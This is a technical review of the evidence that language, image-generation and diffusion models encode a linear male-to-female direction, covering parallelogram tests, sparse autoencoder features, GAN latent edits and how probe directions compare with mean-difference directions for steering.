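The differences are all perpendicular to each other, so no two pairs share a direction. But if we project each difference by keeping only the sum of its first two numbers and the sum of its next two, differences with the same label become identical. If we had instead labeled the first and third differences "male–female", a different projection would have made those two identical.

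The same thing can happen with real data. If none of the differences is a linear combination of the others, some linear map makes all the differences with the same label identical. Random differences meet this condition as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions. The hidden states of Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 dimensions, so the method can produce parallelograms from noise when the list has only a few hundred word pairs.

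This problem affects the tighter clusters but not the finding about word length, which came from a principal axis and so didn't depend on the labels. Li and colleagues don't report testing the projection on pairs left out of the fitting, so the improvement could be real, an artefact, or some of each.

Testing a held-out pair would distinguish these possibilities. In the example, suppose the difference for a new male–female pair is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). It projects to (0, 0), so it has nothing in common with the first two. If male–female pairs shared a direction, the new difference would project near (1, 0). The held-out words should also not appear in the other relations, so that the projection can't be fitted to them.

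A stricter test would fit the projection on other relations, such as country–capital and singular–plural, without any male–female pairs. If the projection only removes distractions such as word length, it should still make male–female differences more parallel. The attention-head filter that Feucht and colleagues applied to Llama-2-7b comes close to this standard, because they chose the heads without any analogy pairs.

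The introspection study is an example of held-out testing with discriminant analysis. The researchers added 500 concept vectors, one at a time, to the hidden states of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. They then used discriminant analysis to predict from each vector whether the model would notice it often. Because the hidden states have more than 5,000 dimensions, this method could perfectly separate almost any division of the 500 vectors into two groups. The researchers therefore tested each fifth of the vectors with a projection fitted to the other four fifths. The accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the cutoff for "often" partly to make the two groups easy to separate.

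### Why an autoencoder may have no vector for "queen"

Li and colleagues' failure to find parallelograms among autoencoder features is weak evidence against a male-to-female direction, because hidden states can form a parallelogram even when the features don't. Suppose each hidden state is a sum of concepts, so that king is royal + male, queen is royal + female, man is male and woman is female. These four hidden states form a parallelogram. An autoencoder can rebuild them exactly from three features, "royal", "male" and "female", with at most two active at a time. It needs no feature for "king" or "queen", and three feature vectors can't form a parallelogram.

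A larger dictionary might well have a feature for "queen", since training favours using few features at once and this one could replace both "royal" and "female". But this wouldn't guarantee a parallelogram either. If "royal" and "female" are still active alongside the "queen" feature, it only has to supply what they leave out, such as associations with bees and chess. The difference between the "queen" and "king" features might then have nothing to do with gender.

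In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe how adding features makes an autoencoder's reconstruction more accurate but tends to split a general concept into many specialised ones. Their autoencoder, trained on Gemma 2-2B, attaches a small second autoencoder to each general feature. The general feature for marriage, for example, has specific versions for divorce and engagement. The vector for a specific concept is the general concept's vector plus a vector for the specific concept given the general one, so "corgi" is "dog" plus "corgi, given dog".

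If "king" and "queen" were specific versions of "monarch", the vector for "monarch" would cancel in queen − king, just as a baseline does. The difference would then lie in the small subspace for "monarch", while sister − brother would lie in the subspace for "sibling". Nothing in the design makes these two differences parallel, so comparing them would test whether they share a gender direction.

Even a single concept can be spread over many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, whose hidden states often lie along a curve. The autoencoders tended to cover the curve with many overlapping features, each active for part of the range, so no single feature was enough to show the curve's shape. This may be less of a problem for "male" and "female", which are only two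 values.

Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, because similarity of direction isn't always enough to identify a group. They also point out that an autoencoder that reconstructs hidden states accurately must preserve their geometry. If the hidden states for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, the sums of all the features active for each word should therefore form one too. But since these sums are approximately the hidden states, testing them adds little to testing the hidden states directly.

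### One axis or two features?

The usual autoencoder can't give a feature a negative activation, so it needs one feature for the male end of a male-to-female axis and another for the female end. Zhu and colleagues argue that this fragments concepts that have two opposite ends. Their alternative keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. In sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one feature had a positive activation for "man" and a negative activation for "woman". One feature can therefore cover both ends, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

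When there are two features, it is tempting to expect them to point in opposite directions. They don't have to. In Korchinski and colleagues' model of word embeddings, one direction separates gendered words from neutral ones such as "table", and another separates female words from male ones. Write h for the first and g for the second, so that the female feature is h + g and the male feature is h − g. If h and g are perpendicular, then

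$$\cos(h+g,\; h-g) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2 - \lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2} .$$

The cosine is −1 only if h is zero. If h and g have the same length, the two features are perpendicular, but the difference between them is still 2g, which points from male to female. Perpendicular male and female features therefore don't show that the model lacks a gender axis.

The male and female ends of the direction may also differ in how much they contribute to the output. *Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, to examine how Gemma-2-2B continues "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Among features that contributed at least 1.0, those related to gender supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of the activation behind "man".

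Steering gave a similar result. Steering the female features at a strength of −0.1 was enough to change the model's top prediction from "woman" to "man", but steering the male features at −1.0 didn't produce a female noun after "John". The author suggests that the model treats people as male by default and that the female features override this default.

This asymmetry is consistent with a male-to-female direction. In a symmetric code, male words might be at −1 on the gender axis, neutral words at 0 and female words at +1. With a male default, male words would be at 0 and female words at +1. Woman − man and queen − king point the same way in both codes, because a difference doesn't depend on where zero is. The asymmetry matters more for steering, because if the male features do little, removing them leaves the male default in place. Changing "man" to "woman" would then require adding the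 female vector.

The experiment used only one male name and one female name, which is too few to settle the question, and the author was unsure whether the percentage was the best measure. "Man" might also need less support from gender features because it is a common word after "was a young", which would tell us little about how hidden states represent gender. The author's quick checks in other languages suggested a male default in German and French and a female default in Spanish, but commenters pointed out that some of the test sentences revealed the gender. The German sentence, for example, used "junger", the masculine form of "young".

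### What a test on averaged vectors would have to control

The best evidence on gender from averaged hidden states is still An and colleagues' study, which found that male–female differences partly share a direction in four models. The study didn't need a baseline, since subtracting the same one from both vectors wouldn't change their difference. Three larger studies of averaged vectors appeared between August and November 2026. None reports a test of male–female pairs, but they show what else can raise or lower the cosine between two differences.

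One problem is having too little text. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites chosen for their relevance to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. The vector for a pair is the average hidden state for one side minus the average for the other, so it corresponds to queen − king rather than to "queen" alone. Scherbakov and colleagues preferred a named opposite to a common baseline because most emotions in a typical list are negative. Subtracting the average of those emotions from the average for "calm" would mostly give a direction from negative to positive, rather than from anxious to calm.

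With eight stories per side, two vectors for the same pair of opposites, each from its own sample of stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories it was 0.91 to 0.93, and with 500 it was above 0.99. This puts a limit on how parallel two differences can appear. If r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates of each difference, and the noise in the estimates is independent, then

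$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \sqrt{r_1 r_2} \times \text{true cosine} .$$

With eight stories per side, two perfectly parallel differences would have a measured cosine of about 0.43, and a true cosine of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.2. Vectors can classify stories accurately even when they are computed from too little text to estimate these cosines well. The eight-story vectors separated new stories with a median area under the curve of 0.81 to 0.93.

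Concept vectors can also align by chance much more than random vectors do. The participation ratio of Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors in Qwen3-8B was 10.3, so two of them typically have a cosine of about ±1/√10.3, or ±0.31, compared with ±0.016 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The biggest shared axis, which accounts for 23% to 25% of the total squared length in the three models, runs from bad to good, and pairs such as earning trust and breaking trust lie close to it. If stories about queens and mothers were warmer than stories about kings and fathers, the male–female differences would partly align along this axis. Removing the bad-to-good direction before measuring the cosines would reveal this problem, but shuffling the pairs wouldn't, because the shuffled pairs would contain the same contrast in warmth.

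The words in the texts are another possible source of alignment. Gangloff's November study includes a close mathematical counterpart of the male–female test, using 21 pairs of structures whose definitions differ by one requirement. For example, a monoid becomes a group if every element has an inverse. If "add inverses" were a direction, the vector differences for all such pairs would be parallel. Differences for the same requirement had a mean cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for different requirements. Vectors built from word counts of the same texts had a higher mean cosine, 0.17.

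Vocabulary is an even greater concern for gender, because texts about queens contain "she" and "her", while texts about kings contain "he" and "his". Averages over whole texts would therefore differ in much the same way for every pair. Running the test on word counts from the same texts would show how much of the alignment comes from such words. An and colleagues reduced the problem by swapping one word of a pair for the other in the same sentences.

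Gangloff's main finding is that the vectors reflect how close two mathematical concepts are, but not which includes the other. Every group is a monoid, so texts about groups should score higher on the "monoid" vector than texts about monoids do on the "group" vector, relative to each concept's own texts. This order held for only 54% to 59% of such pairs, which is no better than chance given the sample size. But a probe could detect from the models' hidden states whether an object belonged to a structure, with an area under the curve of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. The models therefore had information that the averaged vectors lacked. By the same reasoning, a failed parallelogram test on averaged vectors wouldn't prove that a model lacks a male-to-female direction.

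Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models with 1,035 of their pairs. At the best layer and strength for each model, the outputs scored 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 on a combined measure of fluency, relevance and how clearly they expressed the concept. In an August audit of 17 models, Wu and colleagues found that comparing such effects between models is harder than it seems. They used 24 concepts, including cities, people and animals. For example, they measured whether a vector for Paris raised the odds of "Paris" over "Tokyo".

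When Wu and colleagues added the same multiple of each raw concept vector, steering seemed to become more effective as the Qwen3 models got larger. But the vectors' length varied from 12% to 27% of the hidden states' length, so the same multiple was a stronger push in some models than in others. They then scaled each push to the length of the hidden states, used some concepts to choose the layer and strength, and tested on the rest. Steering still worked at every size, but its effectiveness no longer showed a clear trend with size. Correcting the scaling, the choice of layer and strength, or the measure of success was enough on its own to remove the trend.

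They also required that a vector for the competing concept reverse the effect and that random vectors not produce it. In a comparable test for gender, researchers would choose the layer and strength using pairs such as uncle–aunt, then apply them to king–queen. The "queen" vector should raise the odds of "queen" over "king", the "king" vector should lower them, and random vectors of the same length should not consistently shift them in either direction.

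## Do image networks have a male-to-female direction?

Networks that generate faces have a direction that makes a face look more male or more female, but moving along it usually also changes the face's apparent age, and sometimes whether it has glasses. The experiments mostly show that the same vector changes how male or female many different faces look. They rarely check whether the difference within one male–female pair matches the difference within another, as the parallelogram test does for words. There is much less evidence about gender in networks that classify images.

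The term "concept vector" means different things for image generators and image classifiers. A generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Its concept vectors are averages of codes or directions in the space of codes, and researchers test them by changing a code and looking at the new picture. A classifier turns a picture into a label. Its concept vectors are lists of weights on filters, the pattern detectors that each layer applies across the whole image. These vectors can show whether a concept is readable from the network, but adding one to a layer doesn't produce a picture.

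### Adding and subtracting faces

The first well-known experiment used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator together with a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN called DCGAN on about 350,000 faces from the web. Its generator turns a random code of 100 numbers into a face. Following the king–queen example, they added and subtracted codes and gave the result to the generator. For example, the code for men with glasses, minus the code for men without glasses, plus the code for women without glasses, should produce a woman with glasses.

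The arithmetic gave unstable results when Radford and colleagues used one picture per concept. When they averaged the codes of three pictures per concept, the generator consistently produced the expected faces. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave only noisy, overlapping images.

A code also determines the pose, the background and everything else in the picture, and averaging helps by cancelling some of that. It may also help by keeping the result of the arithmetic at the usual length of a code, which has nothing to do with concepts. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, points out that nearly all random codes with many dimensions have about the same length, and that DCGAN's pictures get worse at points much closer to the origin. If three codes point in unrelated directions, adding two and subtracting the third gives a vector about √3, or 1.7, times the usual length. An average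 of three codes is shorter than a single code by the same factor, so adding two averages and subtracting a third gives a vector of about the usual length.

DCGAN's arithmetic is weak evidence for parallel differences. Radford and colleagues showed pictures but reported no success rate or cosines. A generator also produces some face for most codes, so the sum can produce a woman with glasses even if it isn't at the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

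### A boundary between male and female faces

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, replaced the handful of examples with half a million. Their method, InterFaceGAN, looks for a flat boundary between the codes of male and female faces. They applied it to PGGAN, a generator trained on celebrity photographs, whose codes have 512 numbers:

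1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score each face for gender with a separate network, trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "male" and "smiling".
3. Take the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and train a linear classifier on the codes of 70% of them.
4. Use the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length one, as the gender direction **n**.

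To edit a face with code z, they generate a new one from z + αn. A positive α makes the face look more male, and a negative α makes it look more female.

The boundary put 98.7% of the held-out faces from step 3 on the right side, and 84.2% of the 480,000 faces that step 3 hadn't selected. The second figure is more informative, because the first excludes every face whose gender the scoring network scored as ambiguous. White had earlier used a simpler direction, the average code of male faces minus the average code of the others. This direction correctly classified 81% of the real photographs in CelebA in one generative model and 80% in another, compared with 98% for a network trained for the task.

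As with words, accurate sorting doesn't show that male–female differences are parallel. The edits are better evidence, because the same vector changed the apparent gender of different faces. A test closer to the one on word pairs would fit one male–female boundary for young faces and another for old ones, then measure the cosine between the directions perpendicular to them.

The edits also work only over a limited range. A random code's position along n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so fewer than one code in a million lies beyond 5. Shen and colleagues found that faces pushed past that distance no longer looked like the same person. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, measured the change in identity with a face recognition network. On a scale from 0 to 1, gender edits in PGGAN changed identity by 0.61, the most of the five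 attributes tested, compared with 0.24 for smile edits.

### Age, glasses and smiles

In PGGAN, the direction towards male faces had a cosine of 0.49 with the direction towards older faces, 0.52 with the direction towards glasses, and −0.10 with the direction towards smiling, which makes it almost perpendicular to smiling. The male direction is about as close to the glasses direction as two male–female differences in word2vec are to each other. About 37% of the male direction's squared length lies in the plane of the age and glasses directions.

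The cause is probably the photographs. The coordinates of PGGAN's random codes are independent and equally variable, so for two directions of length one,

$$\operatorname{corr}(n_1\cdot z,\; n_2\cdot z) = n_1\cdot n_2 .$$

If men in the photographs are older on average, a generator that imitates the photographs has to reproduce that pattern. If each trait also depends on a code's position along one direction, the male and age directions can't be perpendicular. The measurements fit this explanation. Among the generated faces, the male score had a correlation of 0.42 with age and 0.47 with glasses, close to the two cosines. The longer study found similar correlations in the training photographs.

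Smiling shows how an imbalance in the data can affect a vector. White reports that 17% of CelebA's photographs show smiling men and 31% show smiling women. Since 42% of the photographs show men, about 40% of the men and 53% of the women smile. (White gives these rates as 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the photographs.) If traits add up in the code, subtracting the average man's code from the average woman's gives a vector that includes 13% of the smile vector. White noticed the reverse effect in an online service that removed smiles and also made the faces look more male. Repeating some photographs until smiles were equally common among men and women fixed the problem.

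Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, balanced four traits at once. They generated a million faces with PGGAN and chose 1,000 so that all 16 combinations of gender, age, glasses and smiling were about equally common. The difference between the average male and female codes then served as the direction. They compared it with InterFaceGAN's direction, and with a corrected version that Shen and colleagues make by subtracting the part that overlaps with the other three directions. These are the changes in the scores after a step of the same size towards male:

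| Gender direction | Male | Older | Glasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| InterFaceGAN, overlap subtracted | +0.41 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Balanced sample | +0.42 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

Both corrections removed most of the change in age and kept more than 80% of the effect on gender. So PGGAN has a gender direction that has little effect on these three traits, but a classifier finds a different direction in an ordinary sample.

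The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but the side effects of editing along them can differ, so the cosine doesn't determine how much an edit will change the picture. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.39 and the male score by 0.34, while its gender direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09. Glasses are rare in these pictures, so most faces probably start too far from the glasses boundary for a small edit to move them across it.

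StyleGAN, a later face generator, gives another reason for caution. It first converts the random code into a second code, whose coordinates don't have to follow a bell curve. Shen and colleagues found that almost all the trait directions were perpendicular to each other in this second space, yet moving a code towards older faces still added glasses. They suggest that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses but happened to be perpendicular to the glasses direction. That is possible only if a flat boundary doesn't perfectly separate faces with glasses from faces without them.

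Balancing also works only for traits that somebody has labelled. *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021) gives an example where moving a white person's code along the gender direction made the person look Asian. Hair is harder still, because it is partly a side effect and partly what makes a face look male or female. Shen and colleagues note that hair affects gender in their edits but give no figure for it. They also trained a second network to imitate their female-to-male edits, and it added a moustache to a face that was already male. The male direction seems to add typically male features even to faces that already look male.

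### Weights on a classifier's filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for concept vectors in networks that recognise objects, mainly AlexNet. They used more than 60,000 images with labels for concepts such as objects, parts and colours. For each concept, they kept the network fixed and trained a linear probe on a layer, with one weight for each filter's average activation over the image. These weights form the concept vector. A second version uses where each filter is strongly active to predict which parts of the image show the concept.

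Fong and Vedaldi computed grass + blue − green using the second kind of vector, scaled to length one. The nearest concept was "sky", with a cosine of 0.17, followed by "patio" and "greenhouse" with 0.10. Tree − wood gave "plant" with 0.36, and person − torso gave "foot" with 0.12. Their examples include no male–female pair, so Net2Vec provides no direct evidence for a male-to-female direction.

The evidence is modest even for colours. The lists leave out the input concepts, which would almost certainly have come first, just as "king" does in the test on words. The cosine of 0.17 is also low, because the layer has 256 filters and the best match among 682 random vectors, one for each concept, would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. The right concept did come first, well ahead of the next one, which is stronger evidence, but that is one example out of a few.

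The same method could test for a male-to-female direction if the images had suitable labels. Researchers would train classifier weights for labels such as "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", then compare the difference between "man" and "woman" with the difference between "boy" and "girl". These differences between weights needn't point the same way as differences between average activations.

### Concept Algebra in diffusion models

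Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the model estimates how to change the noisy image y to make it more probable given the prompt x. This estimate is a vector with as many numbers as y, called the score:

$$s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y\mid x).$$

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, treat the score as the prompt's representation. Their theory relies on causal separability, as Park and colleagues' does for words, but defines it for images. For gender and profession, it means that an image splits into a part that depends on gender, a part that depends on profession, and a remainder, and that the model could generate each part without knowing about the others. The probability of the image is then a product of factors. The logarithm turns the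 product into a sum, as it did for word counts, so the score is a gender term plus a profession term plus a remainder. It follows that

$$s[\text{female nurse}](y) - s[\text{male nurse}](y) = s[\text{woman}](y) - s[\text{man}](y).$$

This is an exact parallelogram, but only for a given noisy image y. The gender direction can differ for another image, or for the same image one step later, so the theory doesn't predict one fixed vector like the one in InterFaceGAN.

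To edit an image, Wang and colleagues compute the difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman" at every step. If P is the projection onto that direction, the new score is

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-P)\,s[\text{original prompt}] + P\,s[\text{new prompt}].$$

The edit replaces the gender part and keeps the rest. The model Stable Diffusion almost always produced men for the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician". After Wang and colleagues replaced the gender part with the one from "a person", the model produced both men and women. Averaging the gender parts of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous nurses.

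Their most useful result for the parallelogram question is that a direction computed from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" failed to make a nurse male, although the man–woman direction worked. Causal separability fails here because sex looks different in different species; male deer, for example, have antlers and men don't. So the model has one male–female difference for people and another for deer. All of this evidence about gender consists of sample pictures. The experiment with human raters was about artistic style, and the raters preferred Concept Algebra's images 48% of the time and each of the two alternatives 16% of the time.

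Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, tested how well cuisines can be separated from ingredients. They projected the vectors for many prompts onto the cuisine directions and used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how clearly the cuisines formed separate clusters. They then removed the average effect of each ingredient and measured again. If cuisine and ingredient are separable, the score should change little.

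The result depended on the wording. With prompts of the form "chicken in Chinese cuisine", the score rose from 0.33 to 0.61, so ingredients had a large effect on the cuisine directions. With "food in Chinese cuisine made with chicken", it rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. For foods with strong regional ties, such as sushi and tacos, the score rose from −0.17 to 0.54, and an attempt to make bread Japanese produced sushi with a bread-like top. Gender and profession could be mixed in the same way. A model trained mostly on images of male pilots may not separate being a pilot from being male, even though nothing about a pilot's appearance requires a man.

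### Distances to "man" and "woman"

A second study, *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024), used vectors from the middle layer of a diffusion model's network. It compared prompts with the same random noise and averaged over many noise patterns. One experiment removed the words that revealed gender from descriptions of men and women in ten professions, then measured how far each vector moved. For pilots, the vectors for the female descriptions moved further than those for the male ones, which suggests that the model's default pilot is male. For teachers, there was almost no difference.

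They then generated images from the neutral descriptions and classified them with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP classified 58% of the teachers as female, 45% of the doctors and under 2% of the pilots. Across the ten professions, the share classified as female has a correlation of −0.86 with the gap between the female and male distances.

The other experiment is closer to a test of a direction. Zeng and colleagues compared neutral descriptions of faces with "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". If m and w are the vectors for these two prompts, scaled to length one, and x is the vector for a description, the difference between the two cosine distances is

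$$(1-\cos(x,w)) - (1-\cos(x,m)) = \frac{x\cdot(m-w)}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

This score is the description's position along a single man–woman difference, much like the she–he score for words. A description of a bald person with a beard scored 0.20, on the male side, and one of a person with shoulder-length curls scored −0.21, on the female side. Descriptions further towards the female side produced more images that CLIP classified as female.

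So a position along this difference predicts what the model will draw. But we can't tell from one difference whether several are parallel. Researchers could test this with the profession prompts by subtracting the vector for a male doctor from the one for a female doctor, doing the same for the other professions, and reporting the cosines between the differences.

Many newer diffusion models use transformers, the type of network behind language models. *ConceptAttention* (2025) shows that linear projections of the outputs of their attention layers can locate a concept in an image more sharply than the usual attention maps. This supports the idea that concepts can be read linearly from these models, but locating a concept is a different task from comparing male–female differences.

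### Who or what decides that a face is female?

In most of these experiments, another network classifies whether the edited face is female. InterFaceGAN uses one network both to choose the training faces and to measure the edits, as do Doubinsky and colleagues. If that network relies on long hair to recognise women, the fitted direction will lengthen hair, and the network will then score the edit as a success. Balancing the sample doesn't solve this, because the network also supplies the labels for balancing. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) warns of this problem in its own attempt to rebalance smiling between men and women.

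The scoring networks learned from CelebA's labels. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) stresses that many of these labels are subjective and that most describe continuous traits as yes or no. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016), the vector for "attractive" had a strong positive correlation with the one for makeup and a negative correlation with the one for "male". These correlations reflect both the faces and the judgments of the people who labelled them.

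The same concern applies to the use of CLIP in the diffusion study, particularly for descriptions of hair. If both CLIP and the diffusion model associate curls with women, the model's position for "soft curls" will predict CLIP's classification of the picture even when the person in it could be of either gender. Human raters, or a classifier trained on different photographs, would provide a more independent check, as would reporting how much hair and makeup changed along with the gender score.

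For some traits, researchers can avoid labels. White found that CelebA's labellers tended to call dark photographs blurry, so a vector for removing blur also brightened the picture. Blurring photographs with software and comparing them with the originals gave a vector without this side effect. Researchers can't do this for gender, because they have no photographs of the same person as a man and as a woman to compare.

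## Do different methods find the same direction, and does the model use it?

Different methods generally find different gender directions, even in the same hidden states. The direction that best predicts whether a text is about a woman can be a poor choice for changing the gender, and removing it may hardly affect the model's output. The difference between the average female state and the average male state usually works better for both purposes. But other methods can often still recover gender after researchers remove that direction too.

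### Four recipes

| Recipe | Starts from | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | hidden states with the label female or male | the average female state minus the average male state |
| Linear probe | the same labelled states | the weights that best predict the label |
| First principal component | matched pairs, such as queen and king | the axis with the largest share of the differences' squared length |
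| Weighted mean difference | the model's own next-token probabilities | averages in which a text counts for more if the model leans strongly towards one gender |

For matched pairs, the difference between the two averages equals the average of the pairs' differences, so the first recipe gives the average direction from the earlier tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the third recipe to find their gender direction.

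Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, introduced the fourth recipe, which needs no labels. For each text x, they take the model's probability of a female word as the next token and subtract that of a male word. Texts with a score above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. The female average is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_o)}{\sum_x s_x},$$

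where the sums run over the female texts, s is the score, h is the hidden state at the last token and h̄ₒ is the average hidden state of the neutral texts. The male average has the same form. Cyberey and colleagues scale both averages to length one and subtract the male one from the female one. Without the scaling, the neutral average would cancel, as any common baseline does.

### An example with correlated noise

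Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Male states average (0, 0) and female states average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each gender, both coordinates follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best linear classifier multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

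Its weights point along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the mean difference (a cosine of 1/√1.64, or 0.78).

The second coordinate alone carries no information about gender, but it predicts much of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the gap between the genders at 1, so accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The second coordinate does not help with steering, however. A step of (1, 0) moves a typical male state to where the female states are, whereas a step along (1, −0.8) also changes something unrelated to gender.

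The first principal component, the axis that captures most of the differences between paired words, tilts the other way. If the two words in each pair vary independently, it follows the noise instead of cancelling it and points along (1, 0.74), about 75 degrees from the probe's weights. So three reasonable methods can find three quite different directions in data with only one difference between male and female averages. They would agree if the noise were uncorrelated and equally large in both coordinates.

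Multiplying the probe direction by the covariance matrix recovers the direction of the mean difference. In this example, (1, −0.8) becomes (0.36, 0), which points along the first axis again. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

### Better for reading or better for changing?

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same kind of tilt in image networks. Researchers often use a classifier's weights as the direction for a concept in these networks, and call this direction a concept activation vector. As in the example, the weights tilt to cancel distractors, meaning anything in the data that is unrelated to the concept.

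To measure the error, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could insert themselves: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. They defined the true direction as the difference between the network's internal vectors for the same picture with and without the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than a classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the pictures better. This definition favours the mean difference, since both subtract vectors for pictures without the concept from vectors for pictures with it. But it is the relevant definition for a parallelogram test, which compares differences.

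The choice also mattered when they retrained networks to ignore an inserted concept. In ResNet-18, accuracy on skin pictures that all had a timestamp was 54% before correction, 54% to 60% after a correction based on one of four kinds of classifier weights, and 73% after one based on the mean difference. However, the mean-difference correction also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. On the brightened X-rays, three of the four classifiers gave better results than the mean difference.

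In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment, not gender, in versions of the language models LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. They varied the direction continuously by adding a number λ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. In the two-coordinate example, this gives the direction (1 + λ, −0.8), which starts at the probe's weights and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. They compared the steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

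The best probes had an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. The in-between direction's advantage shrank in one model and disappeared in the other two when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same kind of text they used for steering.

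Correlated noise alone can produce a low cosine between a gender probe and the average male–female difference, so a low cosine is not enough to conclude that a model represents gender twice.

### Which gender vector predicts biased outputs?

Cyberey and colleagues compared the weighted vector with the ordinary mean difference on gender itself, in eight chat models. They gave the models sentences that ChatGPT had written with stereotypically male or female words, and asked for the gender of the person described. In half of the dataset, they had replaced explicitly gendered terms with neutral ones. For new sentences, they measured the correlation between a sentence's position along the vector and the model's female-minus-male score. They then removed the vector at one layer, by subtracting each hidden state's component along it, and measured the typical size of the score again:

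| Model | Correlation, mean difference | Correlation, weighted | Score, untouched | Score, mean difference removed | Score, weighted vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
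| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector predicted the outputs at least as well as the other vector in every model. Some advantage is expected, because the method weights by the same kind of score. The two vectors come from different layers in six of the models, so the angle between them would mean little.

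Cyberey and colleagues call the score a measure of bias. But many of the sentences still state the person's gender, and in those cases a strong preference for "female" may be correct. The experiment is better evidence about whether the models use the direction to report gender, and they clearly do, though to different degrees. The weighted vector had a correlation of 0.98 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, but removing it cut the score by half in Llama and by 97% in Mistral, so a vector that predicts the output almost perfectly may still be only part of what determines it.

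The vector could also partly reflect which word the model is about to write, since the hidden state comes from the last token before the answer. Results on other tasks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a missing pronoun, the sentences' positions along the vector correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female pronouns. However, most sentences were too far towards the female side, and removing the vector worked well only after the researchers corrected for the new task's average. In another task, female first names were on the female side and male names on the male side, even though the question contained no other gendered words.

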